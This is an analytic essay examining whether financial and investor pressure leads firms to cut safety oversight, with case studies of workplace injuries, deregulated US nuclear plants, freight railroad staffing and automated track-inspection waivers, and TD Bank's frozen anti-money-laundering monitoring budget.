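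Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether more workers are injured when firms try to avoid missing earnings forecasts. They matched federal injury records from individual workplaces to the finances of the companies that owned them. The sample covered 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, excluding financial firms and regulated industries, and had 35,350 establishment-years (one workplace in one year). They then compared firms that had met the forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents a share with all the others.

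*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) reports that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at firms that had narrowly met their profit targets. About one in 24 of their employees was injured, compared with one in 27 at other firms. Injuries at these firms rose with output per employee, a sign that people were working faster or longer. The effect was modest, with about 1% more injuries for 10% more output per employee. Injuries also rose when discretionary spending was unusually low.

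The gap was smaller where injuries cost the firm more. Among firms that just met their forecasts, injury rates were about 6% lower in highly unionised industries and nearly 5% lower in states with high workers' compensation premiums. Firms that depended on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record, also had fewer injuries. The break-even condition predicts this pattern for firms with a higher liability share.

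One difficulty with this study is that it sorts firms by their final results. A firm that missed its forecast by a cent was probably under as much pressure as one that beat it by a cent. If the firms that pushed their workers hardest were the ones that met their forecasts, injuries would be concentrated at firms just above the forecast even though the pressure was equal on both sides. Pushing workers harder could still have caused the injuries, but the study is better evidence that cutting corners helps a firm reach its target than that every firm near a target cuts corners.

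An analyst's forecast can be far above or below the break-even point, so a company can miss it by one cent while making large profits, or beat it comfortably while making heavy losses. Madsen's target can also differ from break-even, because it depends on an airline's own recent results. Both studies suggest that safety suffers when managers are close to a number they care about, which may happen at any level of profit. Only Rose's study measures thin margins directly, and it shows accidents rising gradually as margins shrink, with no sign of a cluster around zero.

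The pressure in Caskey and Ozel's study comes from investors, and a monopolist listed on the stock market would face it too. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a 2020 study that found workplace safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms took companies off the stock market. The companies presumably still had the same competitors, but they no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet.

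Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, and that nearby analysts made more difference than distant ones. The relationship was stronger at firms with weak internal governance and in industries with few union members, where others were less likely to be monitoring safety. Managers also talked about safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were present. Well-run firms may attract more analysts, so this correlation is no easier to interpret than Caskey and Ozel's. Both findings can be true, because having more analysts could make a firm safer on average even if injuries rise in periods when it only just meets their forecasts.

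### Does safety spending fall first?

These findings don't show that firms cut safety first. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel had to use discretionary spending as a stand-in. It covers much more than safety, so a fall in it shows only that the firm was economising. Other research suggests that firms near their forecasts economise in several ways at once. UCLA Anderson Review cites studies in which such firms were nearly 14% more likely to underpay workers illegally and released 15% more toxic pollution. Many of the injuries may also have come from a faster pace of work, which has little to do with oversight budgets.

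There is better evidence that a shortage of money causes injuries, whatever firms cut first. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied three events that changed some firms' cash flow but not others': a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits brought home, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. They compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones before and after each event. Injuries generally fell at firms that gained cash and rose at firms that lost it, especially those with high debt. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by roughly 8% to 12%.

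The three events had little in common, so a hidden factor is unlikely to have produced the same pattern each time. The tax holiday in particular gave firms cash without removing any of their rivals, so thin margins can harm safety even when competition hasn't changed. But smaller fluctuations may matter less. When Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time, ordinary changes in cash flow had no visible effect on injuries, although higher debt did.

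Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is especially vulnerable to cuts because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. The safety managers they spoke to repeatedly described tight budgets as an obstacle. But Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, so a firm may not know whether it cut safety by more than it cut advertising. This makes the argument hard to test.

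In *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013) modelled how an airline's finances affect its safety investment, and how safety investment and accidents affect each other. Safety investment reduced accidents, but an airline's financial condition didn't appear to affect either. This conflicts with Rose's result, though finding no effect doesn't rule out a small one. An airline could also keep its total investment steady while moving money from inspections to new equipment. Even so, this is the most direct of these tests of whether airlines cut safety spending first.

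## US nuclear plants after electricity deregulation

Electricity deregulation allows the comparison that airline deregulation didn't, because only part of the US nuclear industry went through it. Until the late 1990s, utilities with local monopolies owned the country's commercial reactors, and regulators generally let them charge enough to cover their costs. The utilities then sold almost half of the 103 reactors to merchant generators, independent companies that sell power at wholesale market prices.

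Many people expected deregulation to make nuclear plants less safe. In ZNetwork's *Deregulation of the U.S. electricity*, Paul Gunter, who ran a reactor watchdog programme, called it "the most dangerous time we've seen" and predicted that owners would cut maintenance to save money. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, described similar worries among officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. It also cited a private forecast that competition would push electricity prices below production costs at as many as 37 nuclear sites.

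### Comparing sold and unsold reactors

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested these predictions with a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold and subtracts the change at those they kept:

effect of sale = (after − before, sold reactors) − (after − before, unsold reactors)

Suppose malfunctions fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.6 at unsold ones. The estimated effect of the sale is then 0.2 fewer malfunctions a year. The other 0.3 presumably came from something that helped the whole industry, such as better equipment. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales, so Hausman also adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology.

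Hausman used four measures of safety. One was initiating events, which are unplanned changes in a reactor's power that indicate a malfunction. The others were fires, workers' exposure to radiation, and escalated enforcement actions, which the NRC takes over more serious violations. She found that all four fell at sold reactors relative to unsold ones. The estimates are imprecise because these events are rare, but the results held when she changed details of the statistical model.

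The sold reactors also ran more. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the accompanying consolidation of ownership were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. In an earlier version (2011), they valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year.

Shorter outages could be a bad sign, since plants do much of their maintenance while a reactor is off for refuelling. An owner can shorten an outage by planning the work better or by skipping some of it. If the new owners had mostly skipped work, malfunctions should have become more common, especially with the reactors running for more hours. Hausman's results suggest that malfunctions did not become more common.

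### Why an idle reactor makes maintenance pay

Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $60 per megawatt-hour takes in $1.44 million a day. When it stops, the owner loses that revenue but still pays the staff and the debts.

Suppose the owner can spend $1 million a year on maintenance that cuts the yearly chance of a 30-day unplanned shutdown from 20% to 10%. The shutdown would cost about $43 million in lost revenue, so the maintenance saves $4.3 million a year on average. A regulated utility that could pass 90% of the same loss on to its customers would save only $430,000 a year, less than the $1 million it would spend.

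Hausman thinks safety improved because merchant generators had more to gain from good maintenance than utilities whose prices followed their costs. This is a hypothesis, since her data cover safety outcomes and not maintenance budgets. But it fits the gain in output, and it shows how competition can raise the liability share. The owner pays for a malfunction through lost sales, even if nobody is hurt and nobody sues. Those losses are also immediate, while the benefits of most safety spending come later.

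### The dispute over the improvement

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the finding on initiating events. After correcting what they considered problems with the methods and data, they found that the sales had a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. The effect was no longer significant when they used only data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*, published in the same journal.

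An improvement that depends on two years of data is fragile. If new owners ran their reactors more safely, the benefit should have appeared in other years too, since half of the sales Hausman studied had happened by 2001. But dropping years leaves fewer rare events, which makes a real improvement harder to detect. Lei and Tsai's criticism also concerns initiating events, not fires, enforcement actions or radiation exposure.

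Even if they are right, their result is no evidence that the sales made reactors more dangerous. The critics of deregulation had predicted harm, and neither side of this dispute found any, which is a serious problem for the claim that competition leads firms to cut oversight. The case for an improvement is weaker, and any improvement may not be due to competition alone. The sales also changed who ran the reactors, and the three largest companies ended up with a third of US nuclear capacity. Experienced operators might have improved a plant under any system of pricing.

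None of these studies can measure the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year. Fifty such reactors would average 0.05 severe accidents over ten years. If the sales had doubled the risk, the average would be 0.1, and there would most likely still have been no accident. Hausman therefore has to assume that the risk of disaster rises and falls with the smaller events she can count.

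### Northeast Utilities and the Millstone reactors

Northeast Utilities, New England's largest power company, owned the three Millstone reactors in Connecticut. In the late 1980s its managers expected competition and wanted to cut costs, according to a state-commissioned audit that GAO describes. They decided to stay close to the minimum that regulators would accept, so they deferred maintenance and let a backlog of known problems grow. The company later concluded in its own review that too much emphasis on cost containment was one root cause of its poor performance in 1990 and 1991. A consultant also found that staff bonuses put too much weight on cost and production and too little on safety.

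In 1996, Time's *Nuclear Warriors* reported that Northeast was cutting its nuclear workforce of 3,000 by a third over five years. A senior executive said the plants would survive only if the company ran them "like a business" and stopped "throwing money at issues". The chief executive said the cuts would not undermine safety. The maintenance backlog was already years old by then, so deferred maintenance explains Millstone's condition better than the job cuts do.

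Northeast kept looking for problems but often didn't fix them. In *EA-96-034* (1997), a letter proposing a $2.1 million fine, the NRC wrote that the company's audits generally identified weaknesses well, but that managers' responses were often slow and incomplete. In one case, a temporary modification to a cooling-water tank relied on ropes and hoists that were not in the approved design. The violations did not harm the public. But key safety systems at Millstone's Unit 2 failed about seven times a year, compared with an industry average of about three, according to GAO.

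A company that ignores its auditors also discourages everyone else from reporting faults. Time described a 1996 internal document according to which 38% of Northeast's employees did not trust managers enough to raise concerns willingly. The NRC had fined Northeast three times since 1993 for discriminating against employees who raised them.

In 1993, workers at Unit 2 found a leaking valve. They tried about 30 times over 74 days to repair it with the reactor running, and eventually damaged it so badly that the reactor had to shut down. The NRC's senior inspector at the site had recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled the inspector because they saw no legal basis for one. The NRC later fined Northeast $237,500, less than the $249,000 to $310,000 that the agency estimated a day's shutdown cost an operator. The cost of downtime can therefore work against safety too, because although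 it encourages maintenance that prevents shutdowns, it discourages owners from shutting down to make repairs.

Northeast Utilities' savings at Millstone proved very expensive. All three reactors were idle by the spring of 1996 and could not restart without NRC approval. Bringing the plant and its design records back into agreement took 300 people at each of two reactors two years and cost more than $500 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Northeast Utilities reported operation and maintenance costs of $551 million at Millstone for 1997, when the station produced no power. The company paid no dividend from early 1997 until late 1999, and it retired the oldest reactor.

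Criminal penalties were small by comparison. Two subsidiaries pleaded guilty to 25 felony counts, and Northeast agreed to pay $10 million, a record for the industry, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Associated Press article *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms* reported that the violations included falsifying the credentials of control room operators.

Bruce Kenyon, whom Northeast hired in 1996 to run its nuclear business, denied that cost-cutting was to blame. He told Nuclear Engineering International that Millstone's resources were in line with the rest of the industry's, and that the real problems were ineffective leadership and inefficient spending. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), which Connecticut's legislature had set up, said that cost-cutting and an arrogant management style both appeared to have caused the shutdowns.

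Both accounts could be right, since a company can spend as much as its peers, waste a lot of the money and still put off repairs. But if Kenyon is right about the budget, Millstone is weaker evidence that oversight spending falls first. The case shows that managers postponed maintenance to save money, but not that they cut maintenance earlier or more deeply than other costs.

This kind of neglect can also occur without competition. GAO describes similar failures at Cooper, a plant owned by a public power district in Nebraska. Some of its problems dated back to its 1974 start-up, and an NRC audit found that its managers were "living with problems, not fixing them".

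Northeast was still a regulated monopoly when it let the backlog grow. The prospect of competition gave it a reason to cut costs, but it didn't yet sell power at market prices, which would have given it more reason to keep the reactors running. Other utilities may have been in the same position before deregulation. If they neglected plants that they later sold, safety at those plants would have been unusually poor before the sale, and a return to normal afterwards would look like a benefit of competition. This could have inflated Hausman's estimates, though Northeast had repaired and restarted two of its reactors by the time it sold Millstone in 2001.

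### Faults that don't stop the reactor

The risk of losing revenue gives owners a reason to maintain the equipment that keeps a reactor running. It gives them much less reason to maintain backup pumps, valves and fans, which may sit unused until an emergency, because a reactor can produce just as much power with a broken backup valve.

Safety rules can close this gap, if they are enforced, by making the owner shut down a reactor when it doesn't repair the backup in time. GAO reports that in January 1995, workers at the Salem plant in New Jersey found that a valve would not open automatically. The rules required the plant to fix it within three days or shut down within the next 12 hours. A second valve failed in February, but the reactor kept running until June. The NRC fined the owner $100,000 for its handling of the two valves, less than half the cost of one idle day.

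The NRC keeps at least two inspectors at every operating reactor site, which makes neglect harder to hide. Even so, the inspectors at Millstone didn't know how far the plant had departed from its approved design, because the agency had stopped checking for this too early. Fines were also too small to matter much, averaging about $132,000 per fined plant in fiscal year 1996.

The NRC's strongest enforcement power was its ability to keep a plant closed. By 1997 it had ordered an operating reactor to shut down only once, but after an owner closed a plant, the NRC could refuse to let it reopen until the owner had fixed the problems. This made neglect far more expensive than any fine could. Hausman argues that the effect she found depends heavily on a strong regulator that can shut unsafe plants, and might disappear if regulation became less strict. The NRC was already expanding its inspections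 in 1997, shortly before the sales began, so the merchant generators probably faced a tougher regulator than Northeast had for most of the previous decade.

The Price-Anderson Act weakens a plant owner's incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because it caps how much the nuclear industry has to pay for one. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the required financial cover at about $660 million, though Congress has since raised it substantially. With that cap, the industry would have paid less than 1% of the damages from a $100 billion accident. The owner would also lose the reactor, which is a strong reason to be careful, but that loss is the same whether the plant is near a city or in a desert.

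The liability share is therefore high for a malfunction that stops production for a week but low for a disaster that contaminates a region. Hausman's measures mostly capture smaller events, for which market incentives are strongest. The public depends much more on the regulator for protection against disasters.

The incentive to maintain a reactor also weakens as it nears closure. A $10 million repair that prevented $4.3 million a year in lost output would pay for itself in a little over two years, so an owner who planned to close the plant next year would have no financial reason to make it. Hausman warns that her results may not apply to plants nearing closure.

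The merchant generators she studied earned large operating profits because the fossil-fuel plants they competed with cost much more to run. Her findings are good evidence that competition needn't harm safety when margins are wide, but they don't settle what happens when margins are thin. Low profits alone might not change much, because a reactor that barely breaks even still loses nearly a full day's revenue each day it is idle. The danger is greater when profits are so low that the owner no longer expects to run the plant long enough to recover the cost of repairs.

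## US freight railroads: staff cuts and automated track inspection

The seven largest US freight railroads cut more than a quarter of their workforce between 2011 and 2021, while their profits rose by more than half. Thin margins can't explain those cuts, and pressure from shareholders is a more likely cause than pressure from rivals. Railroads have since begun to replace some human track inspections with automated ones, so a drop in inspectors' work could mean less oversight or the same oversight at lower cost.

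### Precision scheduled railroading

Precision scheduled railroading (PSR) is a strategy for moving freight with fewer workers, locomotives and railcars. Railroads that adopt it typically run fewer, longer trains and close some of the yards where they sort cars. GAO's *Freight Rail* (2022) reports that six of the seven largest railroads had adopted it, the first in 1998 and the others between 2012 and 2019.

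Railroads and their investors often judge success by the operating ratio:

operating ratio = operating expenses / operating revenue

A railroad's operating ratio is the share of its revenue that it spends on operating expenses. The average for the seven railroads fell from 73% in 2011 to 62% in 2021, and some set a target of 60%. Their revenue after operating expenses rose from almost $18 billion to more than $28 billion, although they moved 11% less freight, measured by weight and distance.

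Activist investors helped precision scheduled railroading (PSR) spread. Hunter Harrison, the executive who developed it, became head of Canadian Pacific in 2012 after the investment fund Pershing Square won a shareholder fight there. CSX hired Harrison in 2017 under pressure from another fund, Mantle Ridge. Regan (2023), testifying to Congress for transport unions, described PSR as pursuing the highest profits through the lowest operating ratios.

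Ownership may help explain how deeply railroads cut staff. BNSF, a Berkshire Hathaway subsidiary with no publicly traded shares, is the only one of the seven that doesn't report using PSR. It cut its workforce by 9%, compared with 39% at CSX and Norfolk Southern. But Kansas City Southern, which was publicly traded for most of this period, kept its workforce roughly steady. CSX also began cutting two years before it adopted PSR.

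Competition explains the cuts less well. Trucks and barges compete for some freight, and rail's share of US freight fell from 35% to 27% between 2011 and 2020. But some customers have only one railroad and no affordable alternative. If rivals had forced the railroads to cut costs, much of the saving should have gone to customers through lower prices, but the railroads' margins widened instead.

### Which jobs the railroads cut

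Railroads cut jobs by an average of 28%. The deepest cuts, of 40%, fell on workers who maintain equipment, including the carmen who check railcars for defects before a train leaves. The number of dispatchers, yard supervisors and similar staff fell by 30%. Jobs maintaining track, bridges and signals fell by 21.5%, almost the same as the 21.3% cut in executives and their staff.

These figures give mixed support to the claim that firms cut oversight first. Job cuts were deepest among equipment workers but smaller than average among track workers. Both groups also include people who make repairs, so we can't tell from the figures how many inspectors lost their jobs.

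The railroads had 32% fewer railcars in service in 2021 than in 2011, which explains some of the equipment cuts. But part of that drop occurred because customers came to own more of the cars, and a railroad must check every car in a train before departure, no matter who owns the car.

Railroads filled some of the gap by having conductors do these checks. Federal rules allow this if the conductor has shown the necessary knowledge. Officials at the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, told GAO that conductors may have less training than mechanical staff and may find fewer problems. Union representatives and inspectors added that railroads limit the time for each check. The checks can therefore get worse even if the number of cars checked stays the same.

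The accident data don't settle whether any of this made railroads less safe. Accident and injury rates went up and down at different railroads between 2011 and 2021, and the FRA found no statistically significant link with the timing of PSR, though it did see short-term increases at some locations. A large and lasting rise in accidents would probably have been visible, but the effects of the pandemic and other changes could hide a modest one. FRA officials also pointed out that maintenance problems may take time to become bad enough to cause an accident.

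All seven railroads told GAO that the changes had improved safety or made no difference overall. One said it had invested in technology to run safely with fewer people. Another acknowledged that derailments rose at first, but attributed this to unfamiliar working methods and said its record later became better than before PSR.

### One analyst for every alarm

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern train of 149 cars derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after an overheated wheel bearing failed. The automated alarm involved had very little human oversight. The wreck burned, and crews later blew open tank cars of vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, criticised that decision.

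Railroads look for failing bearings with trackside sensors that measure bearing temperature as a train passes. Roll Call's *NTSB says bad sensor, poor response worsened East Palestine wreck* (2024) explains that federal rules didn't require these detectors and that each railroad chose its own alarm thresholds. Three detectors recorded the bearing as hotter than the surrounding air. The second, at Salem, about 17 miles before East Palestine, read 103°F and sent a non-critical alert to Norfolk Southern's monitoring desk. The third read 253°F and set off the first alarm the crew received, too late to prevent the derailment.

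One analyst, working from home, was watching alerts from every detector on Norfolk Southern's network that night. The analyst had no formal breaks for meals or the bathroom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024). WYSU (2023) reports that the analyst was dealing with alarms from other trains and didn't immediately see the Salem alert. The desk's supervisor had repeatedly asked for more staff.

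Accounts differ on whether the analyst missed the alert or saw it and judged it non-critical, as Good Morning America reports. Which one happened probably made no difference, because the company's rules didn't require action after one reading at that level. The NTSB also found that the Salem detector failed to register the bearing's true temperature. A second analyst would have seen the same misleading number and applied the same rule.

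Staffing could still have mattered indirectly. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded in its *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) that the desk's procedures and staffing may both have contributed. With more time, an analyst might have compared the Salem reading with the earlier one and asked the crew to stop. At 45 miles an hour, a train takes about 23 minutes to cover 17 miles. A low alarm threshold also produces more alerts and stopped trains, so a company with one analyst has a reason to set it high.

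Norfolk Southern now has two people on duty and is trying for three. Keeping one extra person at the desk around the clock takes four or five employees. If each costs $100,000 a year, Norfolk Southern had been saving about half a million dollars a year, a tiny sum for a company of its size. The supervisor's requests show that managers kept the desk small, but not that they had shrunk it under PSR.

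### Fewer visual inspections

Track inspectors look for faults by walking the line or driving slowly along it. Under rules that date from 1971, they must inspect most busy track twice a week. Automated track inspection uses lasers and cameras on a locomotive or railcar to measure the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails and whether they are level and aligned.

In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, asked for permission for its members to do far fewer visual inspections if they also ran automated ones. On December 5, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request in a five-year waiver.

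| | Ordinary rule | Railroads' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a week | Two a month | One a week |
| Automated geometry inspections | No requirement on most freight track | One a month | One a month |
| Deadline for acting on a geometry defect | Immediate | 72 hours, or 48 for severe defects | 24 hours, or immediate for severe defects |

A geometry defect is a flaw that forces trains to slow to the speed limit for a lower class of track. A severe defect forces them to slow to the limit for a track two or more classes lower. To keep using the waiver, a railroad must have no more than 2 defects and 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles tested. If it exceeds either threshold, it must go back to two visual inspections a week until the track improves.

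Each railroad must also send the FRA a monthly report on its inspections, defects and derailments, which the agency publishes. The waiver bars railroads from cheating by lowering the speed limit just before an automated run, so that the track only has to meet the standard for a lower class, and then raising it again without repairing anything.

However, the 24-hour deadline starts when a qualified employee reviews the machine's data, not when the machine records the defect. The FRA requires a prompt review but sets no fixed time for it. An automated warning can sit unread if too few people are available to deal with it, as at Norfolk Southern's monitoring desk.

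The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) had earlier been more cautious, writing in a proposed rule that geometry measurement was not a substitute for visual inspection. The agency will consider further cuts in visual inspections after the waiver's first year.

### What the machines find, and what they miss

Supporters of the waiver often compare the 0.01 defects per 100 miles that inspectors found in ordinary visual inspections with a rate of 4.54. The higher rate comes from track where BNSF combined automated inspection with fewer visual ones, according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. Both numbers come from BNSF, as the Fifth Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, noted in a case about an earlier waiver.

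The comparison makes sense only for geometry defects, the kind the machines measure. In April 2026, CSX inspectors found 252 defects in 56,989 miles of visual inspection, or 0.44 per 100 miles. That is 44 times BNSF's figure of 0.01, but none of the 252 was a geometry defect.

Another reason the human figure is low is that inspectors pass the same track so often. Someone who inspects a line nine times a month and finds one defect has a ninth as many finds per mile inspected as someone who finds it in one pass. But this would explain only a ninefold gap, and BNSF's is 454-fold, so machines are clearly much better at finding geometry defects.

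Finding these defects also seems to lead to better track. Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* reports that the rate of geometry defects on one major BNSF route fell by 63% between 2020 and a three-month period in 2021. But it isn't clear how much of this improvement came from automated inspection without a similar route for comparison.

The main objection to the waiver is that inspectors also look for problems other than track geometry defects. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), 12 senators noted that inspectors are trained to spot 17 such kinds of problem, including broken ties, missing spikes and objects on the track. BMWED, the track inspectors' union, says machines can detect 26% of track defects. That figure doesn't account for how dangerous each defect is, and a few geometry defects could cause more derailments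 than many minor faults in the ties.

Railroads reply that track geometry reveals other faults indirectly. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads told the Associated Press that if ties and other components fail, the track will move out of position and the machine will detect the movement. This is plausible for rotting ties or shifting stone under the track, but much less so for a boulder on the line or a fresh crack in a rail, which can cause a derailment without first changing the geometry.

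If a fault appears at a random time and only an inspector can see it, it goes undiscovered for an average of 1.75 days with two evenly spaced inspections a week. The average rises to 3.5 days with one inspection a week, and to more than a week with two a month, the frequency the railroads wanted. If inspectors sometimes miss the fault, the delays are longer, but halving the number of inspections still doubles them.

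The safety gain from machines therefore has to outweigh a longer wait to find other faults. Lassen (2025), in *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*, quotes Jared Cassity, an official at another rail union, who pointed out that railroads could already have added more automated inspection while keeping their visual inspections. Cassity argued that their real aim was to cut labour and improve the operating ratio. Yet in 2021 BNSF, which has no stock-market investors to impress, won its own waiver to do fewer visual inspections, which suggests that saving money is an attractive reason to cut inspections under any owner.

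### First results

Union Pacific and BNSF began using the waiver in the spring of 2026. BMWED says it has confirmed that both reduced visual inspections to once a week where the waiver applied. In the first month, inspectors on BNSF's southern network found 2,560 defects and the machines found 157. At Union Pacific, inspectors found about 610 and the machines about 90.

Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026), by contrast, reports that machines found more than 200 geometry defects on its waiver routes between March and September, five times as many as visual inspections alone. Both sets of numbers can be right, since the union counts all defects and the company counts only geometry defects. Union Pacific also says that routine maintenance could safely deal with 96% of the defects its inspectors found. The union's large totals are therefore a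 poor guide to danger, though the remaining 4% could matter a great deal.

*AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), by the union BMWED, reports three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver territory in just over a month. Union Pacific reports none that the track caused. Again, both may be correct, because equipment failures and crew errors also cause derailments.

Some of the union's other findings are harder to explain away. Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for severe defects in the first month. BNSF reported more than 1,000 miles of track that its machines hadn't tested, and Union Pacific reported more than 100. Where a railroad halves its visual inspections and doesn't run the machines, the track gets less oversight than before.

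CSX started implementing its automated track inspection (ATI) waiver on July 1, 2026. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) says the plan covers 4,516 miles of track, including most of the busy Interstate 95 corridor along the East Coast. CSX planned to use nine unstaffed boxcars, two geometry cars and a system mounted on a locomotive. The company's published defect counts come from April, before it reduced its inspections, so they only provide a baseline.

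In that baseline, the machines found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles, or 0.22 per 100 miles, well below the limit of 2. Inspectors who went to check couldn't find a third of them. Some of these may have been false alarms, and others real defects that only appear under the weight of a train. None of the 252 defects the inspectors found themselves were geometry defects, so the two methods were finding different kinds of defects.

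CSX put all 40 sections of its waiver track into one group for the defect limits, so sections with few defects can offset sections with many. Suppose the sections are equally long and 39 of them have 0.2 defects per 100 miles. The last could have 40, twenty times the limit of 2, and the average would still be 1.2. The large group also makes a breach worse for CSX, because twice-weekly inspections would resume on all 40 sections.

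Norfolk Southern had two derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in the three months after its waiver took effect on August 2. But the company told the Altoona Mirror that it hadn't reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines to supplement them (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). If so, fewer visual inspections can't have caused those derailments.

### Cutting oversight or automating it

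Oversight is automated when a machine takes over a check and finds the same faults at least as well and as soon, and cut when neither people nor machines do the check as well as before. The waiver does both. Railroads using it probably oversee track geometry better than they did with visual inspection alone. But for faults that only people can see, it lets them do half as many checks and requires nothing to replace the others.

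This verdict could change depending on how railroads use the time they save. Norfolk Southern said that in an 18-month trial, inspectors who made fewer routine rounds spent more time on things the machines can't check, and that those areas improved. Moving inspectors to switches and other complicated track may make a railroad safer overall, but laying them off reduces its oversight. Under the waiver, railroads must report each month how far visual inspections have fallen, but they don't have to report how many inspectors they employ or where those inspectors spend their hours.

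Union Pacific says its inspection coverage rose from more than 17,000 miles of track in March to more than 29,000 in June. Its waiver territory has about 2,200 miles of track, so the two visual inspections a week required by the old rule would come to roughly 19,000 miles a month. If the June figure counts only human inspections of that territory, the track is being inspected more often than the old rule required. If it includes automated runs or other routes, human inspections could still have fallen by half.

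The most useful evidence would be the number and severity of faults that only people can find, counted per mile of track instead of per mile inspected. If inspectors found as many broken ties and loose joints as before, but in worse condition, the railroad would be catching them later. Comparing these measures with those from similar track that still gets two visual inspections a week would help rule out other causes, such as weather. But railroads choose which routes to include in the waiver, so the comparison could mislead if they choose their best track.

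Derailments are the most important outcome, but they will take the longest to show whether risk has changed. Union Pacific had no track-caused derailments in about five months. If its true average were two in that time, chance alone would still produce none in about one such period in seven. The record therefore can't rule out a substantial increase in risk. The faults that inspectors find are much more common than derailments, so they could reveal a decline in oversight much sooner.

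## TD Bank's frozen monitoring budget and Australia's Robodebt scheme

The freight railroads had comfortable margins, but they also had investors to please and at least some rivals, so it is hard to tell how much competition contributed to their cuts. TD Bank is a more telling case because it held down its spending on anti-money-laundering controls while other banks in the same market spent far more. The Australian government had no competitors, yet it removed human checks from its system for recovering welfare overpayments, and the plan made financial sense only without those checks.

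### How a bank looks for money laundering

The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to look for signs of money laundering and report what they find. A large bank handles too many payments for people to read, so software first checks them against rules called scenarios. One scenario might flag a business that deposits an unusual amount of cash in one week. Each match produces an alert, which an analyst reviews and either dismisses or passes on for investigation. The investigation may lead to a report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau.

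Every alert takes up an analyst's time, so a bank can save money by leaving some payments out of its monitoring system, raising the thresholds or switching scenarios off. TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion and the tenth-largest bank in the United States, left out most of its payments. The details come from the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in October 2024.

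From about 2011, TD's monitoring software did not screen domestic electronic transfers, most checks and transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion went unmonitored, or 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value.

Many of these payments carried little risk. FinCEN found that TD had failed to report about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions, roughly $1 for every $12,000 that went unmonitored. At that rate, a manager could leave the gap open for years and see nothing go wrong. The true figure may be higher, because the $1.5 billion includes only what investigators could identify afterwards.

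In about 2011, TD switched off several monitoring scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses. It intended to adjust them and turn them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. During that time, a supposed jewellery business deposited more than $122 million in cash into one account without triggering any automated alerts. One of the disabled scenarios would have produced about 161 alerts. If an analyst had spent half a day on each, at $50 an hour, the reviews would have cost about $32,000.

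Some of the monitoring TD did have could hardly ever produce an alert. In 2020, the bank added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but TD's personal customers could move only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. Executives later told the bank's regulator that they had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

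### The flat cost paradigm

TD's senior executives expected every department to keep its budget level from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on US money-laundering controls in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, although its profits rose by about 26% over that period. In 2019, the executive who ran the controls wrote to a superior about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, and the budget still stayed roughly flat. Yet that executive and the officer in charge of the US programme both listed keeping costs flat as an achievement in their self-assessments.

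TD's cap applied to every department, so it is poor evidence that firms cut oversight before other costs. But the same cap can harm monitoring more than other work, because the number of payments to monitor grows with the business. If payments grow by 8% a year for seven years while the monitoring budget stays the same, spending per payment falls by 42%, even without accounting for wage increases. Nobody has to approve a cut for this to happen. An advertising department with a frozen budget can still run about as many advertisements as before.

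TD's managers also made deliberate choices to save money. In 2015, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, told TD to monitor high-risk customers more closely. Executives shelved the project to do this in 2016 for lack of resources, revived it, shelved it again in 2017 partly because of cost, and never finished it. At a meeting about the 2020 budget, managers listed several monitoring projects as "opportunities to reduce expenses". They postponed a project to develop new monitoring scenarios and another to monitor some activity by hand, and the bank completed neither.

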